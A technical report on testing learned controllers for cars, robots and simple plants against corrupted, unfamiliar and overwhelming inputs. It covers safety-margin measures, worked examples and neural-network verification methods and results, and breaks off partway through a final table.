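# Testing learned controllers against corrupted, unfamiliar and overwhelming inputs

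## Learned controllers and how their inputs go wrong

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. Control engineers call the machine the plant, and machine-learning researchers often call the controller a policy. Developers train controllers on recorded human behaviour or by trial and error in a simulator, then use them in conditions where cameras get dirty, unfamiliar objects appear and inputs can arrive faster than the computer processes them. Robustness tests measure what the plant does in those conditions.

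### The closed loop

A controller works in a cycle. Sensors take a reading, called the observation, and the controller uses it to compute a command. Motors or brakes carry out the command, the plant moves, and the sensors take a new reading. This cycle is called a closed loop because every command changes the next observation. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes this as a fundamental challenge of putting a neural network in the loop, because the network's outputs influence its own next inputs.

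A learned controller's mistakes affect its later inputs. If a car steers slightly too far left, its camera then films the road from slightly too far left. That view is rare in training data from human drivers, so another error becomes more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. An image classifier's mistakes don't affect which photograph it receives next, so an error rate of 1% stays at 1%.

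*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can accumulate when a controller copies an expert. Suppose the controller errs with probability ε per step as long as it stays in situations the expert reached. Over T separate predictions, it would make Tε mistakes on average. In a closed loop, the bound on expected mistakes is T²ε, because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. With one error per thousand steps and a run of 100 steps, the figures are 0.1 and 10. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right command in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the expected number of mistakes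 then grows only in proportion to T.

The worst case is harsher for robots, whose commands are continuous quantities such as angles and torques. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the plant is stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially. Their result applies to smooth, deterministic controllers that learn from recorded demonstrations alone. Controllers that output several actions at a time can avoid this growth, and so can simple copying if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's path. If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids exponential growth in every case.

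Driving models that score well on recorded frames can still fail at ordinary road junctions when their errors affect what they see next. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published driving models on turns. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, scores a four-second plan made from a single recorded frame, so a model's errors don't affect its next view. The four models with NAVSIM scores succeeded on 86–95% of the benchmark's turns. When all six drove by themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 36% of the turns on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The best result for any model on any simulator was 68%.

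The failures grew from small errors in heading. One model's plan strayed more than the allowed distance from the human path on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction when it started from the human driver's recorded positions, and on 12% when the model drove on from its own positions. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry, toward whichever side that model handled badly, made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed, while shifting the car sideways by 5 cm made it fail almost none. On straight road most models steered a drifting car back, so errors do not compound everywhere. DAgger helped with turns too. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on driving logs raised this to 51%, and adding DAgger raised it to 76%.

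Open-loop tests, which use fixed recordings, cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states. They can still help predict how models rank in closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight methods and reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and a closed-loop driving score, but only 0.45 for NAVSIM's collision measure. Eight methods is a small sample, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether any of the models drives well enough.

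### Three kinds of learned controller

The simplest learned controllers receive a few measured numbers. A common exercise is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The inputs are its rotation speed and the cosine and sine of its angle, and the output is one torque. A network with ten neurons can control the pendulum. With so few inputs, researchers can describe every situation the controller might encounter, which makes mathematical proofs about its behavior practical.

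A driving pipeline has more parts. A detector marks vehicles and people in each camera image, a tracker links the marks from frame to frame, a predictor estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path. A pedestrian missed by the detector is also missing from every later stage. *Closing the Loop* (2025) attributes driving performance to how prediction and planning interact, which testing the predictor alone doesn't measure. Gao and colleagues tested "end-to-end" models, in which one trained system turns camera images into a planned path.

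A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and usually the robot's own joint positions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) found that most recent ones have three to seven billion parameters. These models compute new commands a few times a second, but the robot needs commands tens of times a second. Developers therefore have the model output action chunks, short sequences of future commands that the robot carries out while the model computes the next ones.

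While a robot executes a chunk of actions, it runs open-loop, meaning that it doesn't use new images. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that leading systems run this way for as long as half a second to a second, so if a cup slips in that time, the robot carries on regardless. In their experiments, they found that long chunks help partly because human demonstrators act partly from memory, and a model that receives only the last frame or two has no access to what they remembered. This was a stronger cause than the usual explanation, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. When the researchers supplied a long enough history, the controllers that replanned most often performed best.

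### The training distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. An input is out-of-distribution when conditions differ from those the training data represent, which is the sense used in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022).

Good behaviour on the training distribution does not guarantee good behaviour outside it. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the recorded examples, but many functions fit those examples equally well and differ elsewhere. For example, the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two plants, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations it has. Any smooth controller that imitates the expert well then destabilises one of the two plants.

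A controller often behaves sensibly somewhat outside its training data, but only a test can establish that. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Everett cites ten papers in which small uncertainties absent from training substantially degraded a learned controller's performance. Sinha and colleagues argue for judging the competence of the whole robot in such conditions. This seems right, because a strange image does no harm if the robot's path stays the same, and even a mildly unusual one may do harm if it comes at the wrong moment.

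### Corrupted, unfamiliar and too many

Corrupted input represents the controller's surroundings inaccurately. For example, mud on a car's camera hides part of an ordinary street. Noise, blur, a dead sensor and tampering also make the observation wrong, even if the scene is familiar to the controller.

Unfamiliar input can be accurate. For example, a camera may deliver a sharp picture of a horse loose on a motorway when the training data contained nothing like it. A cleaner lens or a second camera would not help, because the problem is in what the controller learned.

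In an input flood, each reading may be accurate and familiar. For example, when a crowd leaving a football match crosses in front of a car, the detector reports two hundred pedestrians instead of the usual five. The tracker takes longer to process each frame, so the planner's commands arrive late and are based on a scene that has already changed.

Real conditions can combine corrupted, unfamiliar and overwhelming inputs. Heavy snow, for example, blurs the picture, may be rare in the training data, and can fill a detector's output with false objects. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, defines robustness broadly as continuing to function, perhaps at a lower level of service, after a fault or an incorrect input. It counts both sensor faults and changes in the environment as causes of incorrect input. Distinguishing the three problems in testing is useful because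 they need different repairs.

This report uses "input flood", which is not an established technical term, to mean a sudden rise in the number or rate of inputs, or in the computation each one needs, that exceeds what the system can handle in time. Established terms cover parts of this. Real-time engineers speak of "overload", and of a "deadline miss" when a command is not ready within its control cycle. In *TrackFlood* (2026), "detection flood" means surplus detections that overload a tracker. At 30 frames a second, a model has 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and *Chanakya* (2021) notes that extra processors raise the number of frames handled per second without shortening the delay on each frame.

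*Feedback Scheduling of Priority-Driven Control Networks* (2008) simulated four control loops that together demanded 117.4% of a network's capacity. Fixed schedules could not prevent missed deadlines, and the remedy was to take readings less often. Learned controllers make such planning harder because their computing time can vary. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against treating the longest delay measured on a test set as a controller's limit, because a finite test may not include the worst case.

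Any of these disturbances can be accidental or deliberate. Mud lands at random, but someone who tampers with a road sign can choose the alteration that does the most damage. An attacker can also craft images that are slow to process. Tests with random noise estimate how often accidents cause trouble, but they give little information about the worst an attacker could do. Finding that out requires a search for the most harmful input.

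Faults also differ in how quickly they develop. A cable fails between one frame and the next, a lens fogs over in minutes, and a joint sensor drifts over months. A sudden change leaves little time to react, but software can detect it by comparing successive readings. Those comparisons can all miss a gradual change, even as the total error grows.

### What an average score can hide

Developers usually rate a controller by its return, the total reward it scores in a test run, averaged over many runs from random starting points. Cyranka, Church and Lessard proved in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) that controllers with good average returns can still have trajectories that go wrong and never recover.

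One of their two test problems was the pendulum. The controller loses points at each step for distance from upright, speed and effort, so a perfect score is zero. They compared a deep network, a ten-neuron network trained to copy it, two short formulas fitted to it, and one formula from other researchers' earlier work. They then repeated the test with a different numerical scheme for computing the same physics.

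| Controller | Average return, training simulator | Average return, other scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Earlier published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradient descent | −207 | −604 |

In the training simulator, the published formula looks as good as the deep network. Cyranka and colleagues investigated the collapse in the last column by running an evolutionary search for the starting points with the worst scores. They checked the results with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers so that rounding cannot create a false result. This let them prove that some trajectories are periodic orbits, in which the pendulum repeats the same motion forever and never settles upright.

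The proofs for the published formula cover time steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds under the training scheme, which used steps of 0.05 seconds. Finer steps normally follow the true motion more closely, which suggests that the formula's good average was partly due to a coarse simulator. The proof for the formula tuned by gradient descent holds in the training simulator at that simulator's own step size.

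The search also found a starting state from which one of the fitted formulas scored −9,869.6 in the training simulator. This total is not directly comparable with the averages, because the run lasted 1,000 steps and the averaged runs lasted 200. The score is −9.87 per step, exactly that of a pendulum hanging straight down without moving, a position in which both fitted formulas apply zero torque. The worst run found for the deep network in the same simulator, also over 1,000 steps, scored −426.4.

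Deep networks did best on both problems, which counts against the common hope that a short, readable formula is safer, but they still had bad runs. The second problem was balancing a pole on a moving cart. The deep network averaged 761 with a standard deviation of only 18 when the researchers halved the time step. However, the search found a 2,000-step run with a penalty of about 396,000 on a harsher scale that also counts speed. Cyranka and colleagues could not prove that figure, because the ranges in interval arithmetic grow too wide for a large network over a long run. Both problems are small, and it is unknown how common such runs are in a driving model or a VLA model.

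Averages miss these failures partly because of sampling. If one start in a hundred leads to a bad trajectory, 100 random starts will include no bad ones 37% of the time, and a single bad run among 99 good ones may barely move the mean. The simulated sensors in this study were also exact. A safety margin that engineers compute from average scores therefore starts from a baseline that may already contain failures.

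### Kinds of evidence

Because averages leave so much out, researchers also use other kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can settle, for a given model of the plant, whether any disturbance within a stated limit breaks a requirement. A statistical guarantee puts an upper bound on the failure rate, provided that future conditions resemble the sampled ones. Searching a simulator can show that a failure exists, but a search that finds none proves little. Controlled experiments measure how much a chosen disturbance reduces performance, while trials of safeguards show whether an alarm or a backup controller limits the damage. Incidents with deployed vehicles reveal disturbances that nobody thought to test, and standards set out what a developer has to demonstrate. How to combine all this evidence is unresolved. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* leaves open how results from different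 methods should add up to one level of confidence, and even whether two methods applied to one system are checking the same property.

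## How robustness and safety margins are measured

A safety margin is the distance between current operation and the point where a requirement fails. Before computing one, an engineer has to choose the requirement, the kind of disturbance and the unit. A controller can do well under one set of choices and badly under another.

### A plant with one variable

Let x be a plant's deviation from its target. Without control, the deviation grows by 20% at every step. The controller measures x and applies a command u:

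x(next) = 1.2x + u, where u = −0.7 × (measured x)

The absolute value of x, written |x|, must never exceed 1. With exact measurements, x(next) = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step. A measurement error e changes this to x(next) = 0.5x − 0.7e. All the figures below for this plant are calculated from these formulas.

### Tolerated input error

The tolerated input error is the largest D for which the requirement holds under every sequence of errors no larger than D. It has the same unit as the measurement, such as metres for a distance sensor or brightness levels for an image. In the example, the worst errors all push x the same way. The deviation then climbs towards 1.4D, the solution of x = 0.5x + 0.7D, so it stays within the safe range only if D is at most 0.71.

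This limit applies to errors that may recur at every step, so a single larger error can still be harmless. If the plant is at rest and one measurement is wrong by 1, |x| jumps to 0.7 and then halves at each step, falling below 0.05 four steps later. The limit does not cover readings that arrive late or not at all.

Researchers often test a network on its own by looking for the smallest input change that alters its output. Everett describes this search for classifiers, where the output changes to a different label. Almost any input change alters a controller's output, and many of these changes are harmless. Engineers therefore compute the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from given starting states under given disturbances, and check that it lies inside the safe range.

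The distance to failure can also be measured at the controller's output. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) defines a local margin for a VLA model as the distance from a successful action to the nearest action that makes the task fail. These models output scaled numbers, which stored settings convert into physical movement. If the wrong settings shift the movement by more than the margin, the task can fail even though the images, instruction and model are unchanged. Nobody knows the true margin of a deployed robot, so the paper replays the same outputs under the right and wrong settings and looks for runs that succeed under one and fail under the other.

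### Distance from breaking a timed requirement

Many requirements involve time, such as returning to a lane within three seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing them down, and its robustness value measures how far a whole trajectory stays from violating one. The simplest case is a condition that must always hold, for which Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use this formula:

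robustness = lowest value of c(x(t), t) over the run

Here c is positive while the condition holds and negative when it fails. If the closest a small racing car comes to a wall is 1 metre, the run has a robustness of 1 metre.

STL builds longer requirements from such conditions. "Always" takes the lowest score in the stated period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts' scores. In the example, the run after the single error of 1 scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for always keeping |x| at or below 1. Suppose |x| must also fall to 0.05 or below within four steps of the peak. It reaches 0.044, so this part scores 0.006, and so does the whole requirement. With five steps allowed, the score would be 0.028.

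*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) states that the computed value never exceeds the true distance to a violation, so any error understates the safety margin. However, taking the lowest value can mean comparing conditions measured in different units. If one is in metres and another in metres per second, the engineer's choice of scale affects which of them sets the score.

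A second version of the measure counts time instead of distance. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, define the time robustness of a simple condition as the number of further steps for which it stays true or, with a minus sign, stays false. A condition that holds at steps 3, 4 and 5 and fails at step 6 has a time robustness of 2 at step 3. This captures the effect of acting early or late. A value of zero is ambiguous because it can mean that the condition is about to fail or about to become true.

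Distance and time robustness both describe one trajectory. They reflect the effect of any disturbance in that run, but they don't show its cause or what a larger disturbance would do.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

Control engineers have older measures of how much error in their model of the plant a control loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's response can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. Engineers often express a factor g in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(g). The phase margin is the largest shift in timing, in degrees of a cycle, that leaves the loop stable. Because delays cause such shifts, dividing the phase margin in radians by the frequency at which it applies, in radians per second, gives a delay margin in seconds. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example loop whose gain can rise by a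 factor of 3.6 and whose phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, so its delay margin is about 0.29 seconds.

In the one-variable plant, multiplying the command by g gives x(next) = (1.2 − 0.7g)x. The deviation shrinks only if g lies between 0.29 and 3.14, or −11 to +10 decibels. Below that range, the command is too weak to stop the plant from drifting away. The loop stays stable if every measurement arrives one step late, but with a two-step delay the corrections come too late and x oscillates with growing amplitude.

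These margins cover a worn motor, a wrongly scaled sensor or a constant computing delay, but not random noise, lost readings or delays that vary from step to step. They also measure only stability, and a stable plant can still leave its safe range before it settles.

Gain and phase margins can also mislead when gain and phase change at once. Seiler and colleagues give a loop with a phase margin of 45° that tolerates any gain from 0.2 to 2.1 times the original, yet becomes unstable when both change slightly together. They warn that automated design can produce such loops, because an optimiser may improve each margin while making the combination worse. Training a network is this kind of automated design. The disk margin covers combined changes by treating gain and phase as one complex number and measuring how large a disk of such numbers the loop tolerates. For example, a balanced disk of size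 2/3 includes halving or doubling the gain, phase shifts of up to 37°, and the combinations in between.

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules include gain and phase margins. The classical formulas for these margins assume a linear controller, but neural networks are nonlinear. Junnarkar and colleagues restated the disk margin as a condition that an optimisation program can check for certain networks. Their training method alternates between updating the network to improve the reward and, if the result fails the check, replacing it with a nearby network that passes. The guarantee covers plants that are linear apart from bounded deviations, and they demonstrated the method in simulation on a flexible rod mounted on a cart.

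Where no such proof is available, engineers can measure the margins by trial. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to do this for delay without a model of the plant. The engineer starts the plant near its resting point, feeds the controller observations that are d old, and checks whether the plant stays stable, which shows whether the delay margin is above or below d. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) also finds margins numerically for a learned autopilot, but uses "phase margin" to mean the longest tolerated delay, so a reader comparing published margins should check the units.

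### Runs of lost inputs

The longest tolerated run of lost inputs is the largest number of consecutive readings that can fail to arrive, with normal readings resuming afterward, without violating the requirement. It is measured in control steps, or in seconds after multiplying by the length of a step. It depends on the state in which the loss begins and on what the controller does without a reading.

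Suppose the example controller applies u = 0 while inputs are missing. A deviation of 0.5 then grows to 0.60, 0.72, 0.86 and 1.04, so the plant stays within the safe range for three lost steps and leaves it on the fourth. Starting from 0.9, it leaves on the first lost step, and starting from 0.1, it stays within the range for twelve. If the controller instead repeats its last command, and x has just fallen from 1.0 to 0.5, that command was −0.7. Repeating it pushes x past the opposite end of the safe range on the third lost step.

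This measure covers blackouts, such as those caused by a loose cable or a frozen camera, but not readings that arrive but are wrong, or short losses in quick succession.

### Recovery time

Recovery time is how long a system takes to meet its requirement again after a disturbance ends. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the smallest d for which the requirement is true at time t + d. The paper pairs it with durability, which is how long the requirement then stays true. Both are in steps or seconds. Recovery time alone would favour a car that steers hard back into its lane, even if it may overshoot and leave again, over one that corrects more gently and takes longer but stays in the lane.

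Recovery time depends on what counts as recovered. After the single error in the example, |x| takes three steps to fall below 0.1 and four to fall below 0.05. Recovery time also doesn't measure how serious the failure was, since a car that is back in its lane after one second may have hit something in that second.

### Success rates and the probability of failure

Experimenters often count how many runs succeed with and without a disturbance. From these two rates they calculate an absolute loss, in percentage points, and a retention, which is a ratio:

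absolute loss = clean success rate − disturbed success rate

retention = disturbed success rate ÷ clean success rate

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports VLA models' success rates with and without disturbances, the drop in percentage points, and the share of clean success retained. The last two measures can disagree about which model is more robust. AVA-VLA lost more points than UniVLA (45 against 39) but retained a larger share of its clean success (52% against 50%). Success rates can be measured under any disturbance the experimenter can produce, but the overall figure depends on the mix of disturbances. Ten of the 22 in LIBERO-MOR affect the camera images, so vision has the largest weight.

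The probability of failure is the chance that the controller violates its requirement during a stated run, hour or distance, under a stated mixture of conditions. The usual estimate divides the number of failed runs by the total, and statistical methods can put a confidence bound on it. This estimate treats a run that misses a wall by a centimetre the same as one that misses it by a metre. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore calculate a robustness value for each run and study the distribution of these values. One summary they consider is conditional value-at-risk, the average robustness value over a chosen share of the worst runs.

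### The same plant with a limited command

A neural network's output may level off outside its training range. Suppose the example controller behaves as before for small deviations, but its command never exceeds 0.15 in size. The plant drifts outward by 0.2|x| per step and the controller can push back by at most 0.15, so the plant cannot recover from any |x| above 0.75.

Starting from x = 0.5, two lost steps bring x to 0.72, and the plant slowly recovers. Three bring it to 0.86, which is still inside the safe range when readings resume, but x keeps growing and passes 1 five steps later. The tolerance has dropped from three lost steps to two, and a test that stopped when readings resumed would have missed the failure. Even two lost steps are too many if two more follow after a single good reading.

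The table compares the two versions. Its success rates apply to runs that start anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability and continue until x settles or leaves the safe range.

| Measure | Original controller | Command limited to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error at every step, from rest | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Peak \|x\| after a single error of 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Steps from that peak until \|x\| is below 0.05 | 4 | 2 |
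| Lost steps tolerated from x = 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Steps to fall below 0.05 after two lost steps from 0.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Tolerated gain factor near x = 0 | 0.29 to 3.14 | 0.29 to 3.14 |
| Tolerated constant delay near x = 0 | 1 step | 1 step |
| Success rate, no lost inputs | 100% | 75% |
| Success rate, first three inputs lost | 58% | 43% |
| Retention | 58% | 58% |
| Absolute loss | 42 points | 32 points |

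Limiting the controller's output leaves the gain and delay margins unchanged, because they describe small deviations. It improves the response to a single large error, since the limited controller cannot react strongly to a false reading. Both versions retain the same share of their performance when inputs are lost. The limited version loses less in absolute terms, but it fails more often both with and without lost inputs. An engineer therefore cannot infer tolerance to lost inputs from the gain margin, or the reverse, and has to test each disturbance that the plant may meet.

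Merging the measures into one score does not remove the problem. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) rates a controller as follows:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time ÷ H)

Tail risk is a conditional value-at-risk, H scales the recovery time, and any score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A controller that takes all of H to recover loses only 0.2, so it still passes if the other two terms are zero. This rule may suit a slow chemical process, but it would be hard to justify for a car.

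### Estimating margins during operation

A controller's safety margin changes as it runs, so a margin calculated before deployment doesn't show how close the controller is to failure at a given moment. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Grushin, Woods and colleagues proposed an estimate that a controller trained by trial and error can look up while it runs. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the full method. They measure the margin as the number of consecutive random actions the controller can tolerate. In the video game Pong, a few wrong moves do no harm while the ball is far away, but a single one can lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle.

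The method starts from true criticality, the average reward lost if random actions replace the controller's own for n steps from time t:

c(t, n) = E[total reward with the controller's actions] − E[total reward with n random actions first]

E is the average over many runs, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. To estimate c, the researchers save the game at time t, replay it many times with different random actions, and average the drop in reward. This is too slow for live use, so they also record a faster proxy computed from the network's output. For the training algorithm APE-X, the proxy is the gap between the highest and lowest values the network assigns to its possible actions. For A3C, another training algorithm, it is the gap between the highest and lowest log-probabilities of those actions.

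The safety margins come from 1,000 pairs of proxy and true criticality for each controller, with n from 1 to 32. For each proxy value and tested n, the pairs are used to find the level of criticality that 95% of similar situations stay below. The safety margin is the largest tested n up to which this level always stays within a loss ζ that the user accepts. The results form a table, so a running controller only has to compute its proxy and look up the margin.

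In the shooting game Beamrider, with ζ set to 1, the A3C controller's safety margin averaged 9.2 actions over a whole game and 2.5 actions one step before it lost its ship. The APE-X controller's margin averaged 4.7 and 2.0 actions. On held-out situations, across two games and both algorithms, the true criticality exceeded the 95% level at most 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

Grushin and colleagues also report that 47% of the A3C controller's losses and 22% of APE-X's came when the proxy was in its top 5%. They suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of A3C's losses. Both figures are based on the step just before the loss, which would leave a supervisor almost no time to intervene. No human supervisor took part in the experiment.

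The definition has a weakness, noted in the paper. If the controller is about to fail anyway, random actions barely reduce its reward, so true criticality is low and the margin based on it is large. In the example with the limited command, a plant at 0.9 can no longer be recovered. If the reward depends only on success or failure, random commands of up to 0.15 make no difference, and the formula gives an unlimited margin. The method relies on the proxy being high in such situations, which it often was in Beamrider.

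Random actions are also a poor substitute for some disturbances because they partly cancel each other out, whereas a frozen camera can make a controller repeat the same wrong command. Because c is an average, one unlucky sequence can cause a loss far larger than ζ even when the margin is correct. The researchers also removed the 5% of situations with the highest proxy values before building the table, so it may have no entry for the most critical moments.

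Because the proxy and the controller's actions depend on the same observations, corrupted input such as a false image could change the action and hide the danger at the same time. Grushin and colleagues leave to future work how deliberate attacks affect the margins and whether margins estimated in a simulator hold on a real machine.

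## Mathematical proofs over a bounded set of inputs

A test run checks one input at a time, while network verification covers every input in a set, including inputs nobody would think to try. An engineer specifies the set and an output that must never occur, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the set produces that output. The verifier may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in the set that does produce it, or run out of time without an answer.

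The set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a collision-avoidance system, the box might cover a range of distances and speeds. For a camera image, every pixel might be allowed to change by up to two brightness levels.

### How a verifier works

Many of the networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and this output:

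u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

The network computes u = −x. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants proof that u never differs from −x by more than 0.3. The verifier must then show that x + u stays between −0.3 and 0.3.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. The verifier computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Here each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1, and x + u lies between −2 and 2. These limits are correct but far too loose, since x + u is always 0. They are loose because the method treats x and the two neurons as if each could reach its extreme value independently.

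Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies above the line x/2 and below the line (x + 1)/2. The matching lines for ReLU(−x) are −x/2 and (1 − x)/2. Combining them gives:

−x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5

So x + u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is four times tighter than the interval bounds, because the x terms cancel, but it still doesn't prove the 0.3 limit.

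Branch and bound splits the set and bounds each part separately. If x is positive, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs x, so u is exactly −x. The same holds on the negative side, which completes the proof. If the network had subtracted 1.5 × ReLU(x) instead, the verifier could have tried x = 1, found u = −1.5 and returned that input as a counterexample.

In principle, splitting settles any such question about a ReLU network, because the network becomes linear once every neuron is fixed as on or off. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers are practical because many neurons stay on or stay off across the whole input set, so only the rest need splitting.

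### Aircraft collision avoidance as a test case

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its benchmark version has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced ten requirements for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One is that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

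Verifying four of the requirements on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each takes 186 checks. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per check and left some unfinished. In the field's annual competition in 2026, three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the requirement held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

A counterexample here is an encounter in which one network breaks a requirement at one moment. It doesn't show that the aircraft would collide, because the system issues further advisories as they move. A proof also covers only one decision.

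### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers compared thirteen tools. Each team chose one of several cloud machines of equal cost, and the organisers ran every tool themselves. Each question consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100, so a benchmark with twelve questions counts as much as one with a thousand.

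One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen right ones. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, settled 89% of the questions in a benchmark on classifying sentences but scored zero on it because of 86 penalties. This weighting makes sense for safety work, where a false proof does more harm than no answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

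The organisers don't require a proof that another program can check, so a tool gets its points if it reports that a requirement holds and no other tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, received full marks on one control benchmark even though its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers partly compensate for this with benchmarks whose answers they know in advance, and they name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

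Rounding can also change whether an input very close to the limit counts as safe, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer running the network rounds at every step. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the input set. They still give points if the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

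Four of the benchmarks concern control directly:

| Benchmark | Requirement | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Tools that settled all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu_2023 | Collision advisories obey ten rules | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| cersyve | A learned safe region is truly safe | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| lsnc_relu | A learned energy function shows that a drone is stable | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |
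| linearizenn_2024 | A taxiing controller stays close to a linear model | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 9 |

Cersyve is the most informative for a closed loop. Each question concerns a learned safety certificate, a network that marks some states of a plant as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state meets the safety constraint and that the controller always moves the plant from a marked state to another marked state. If both hold, a plant that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs, even though the verifier checks only one step. Cersyve combines the controller, the plant's dynamics and the certificate into one network so that ordinary verifiers can handle them. Half of the twelve questions had counterexamples, so a trained certificate needs checking before anyone relies on it.

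In lsnc_relu, the learned function acts like energy, and if it falls at every step, the drone settles. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck produced any proofs, while the next best tool found nine counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have helped its tool. The proofs concern a small network that imitates the drone's physics, so they apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

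### Following the loop step by step

Few controllers come with a certificate like those in cersyve. For the others, a verifier computes the reachable set one step at a time. It bounds the commands the network can give for the current set of states, then uses the plant's equations to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe up to the chosen time horizon. Most plants change state continuously, so the verifier must also enclose the states between commands.

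Because each set becomes the input for the next step, slack accumulates. Suppose the two-neuron network above controls the earlier one-variable plant, x(next) = 1.2x + u, and x starts anywhere between −1 and 1. The network computes u = −x, so the true next state is 0.2x, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A tool that bounds the two terms separately gets a range of −1.2 to 1.2 for 1.2x and −1 to 1 for u, which add up to −2.2 to 2.2. This range is wider than the starting one, so the plant appears to diverge when it is actually converging to zero.

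Keeping u as a function of x fixes this. With the linear relaxation, u is within 0.5 of −x, so the next state is within 0.5 of 0.2x and lies between −0.7 and 0.7. This range fits inside the starting range of −1 to 1, which proves that x never leaves the starting range. Splitting at x = 0 removes the remaining looseness in the bound. The table gives the largest |x| that each method allows.

| Steps | True value | u kept as a function of x | Terms bounded separately |
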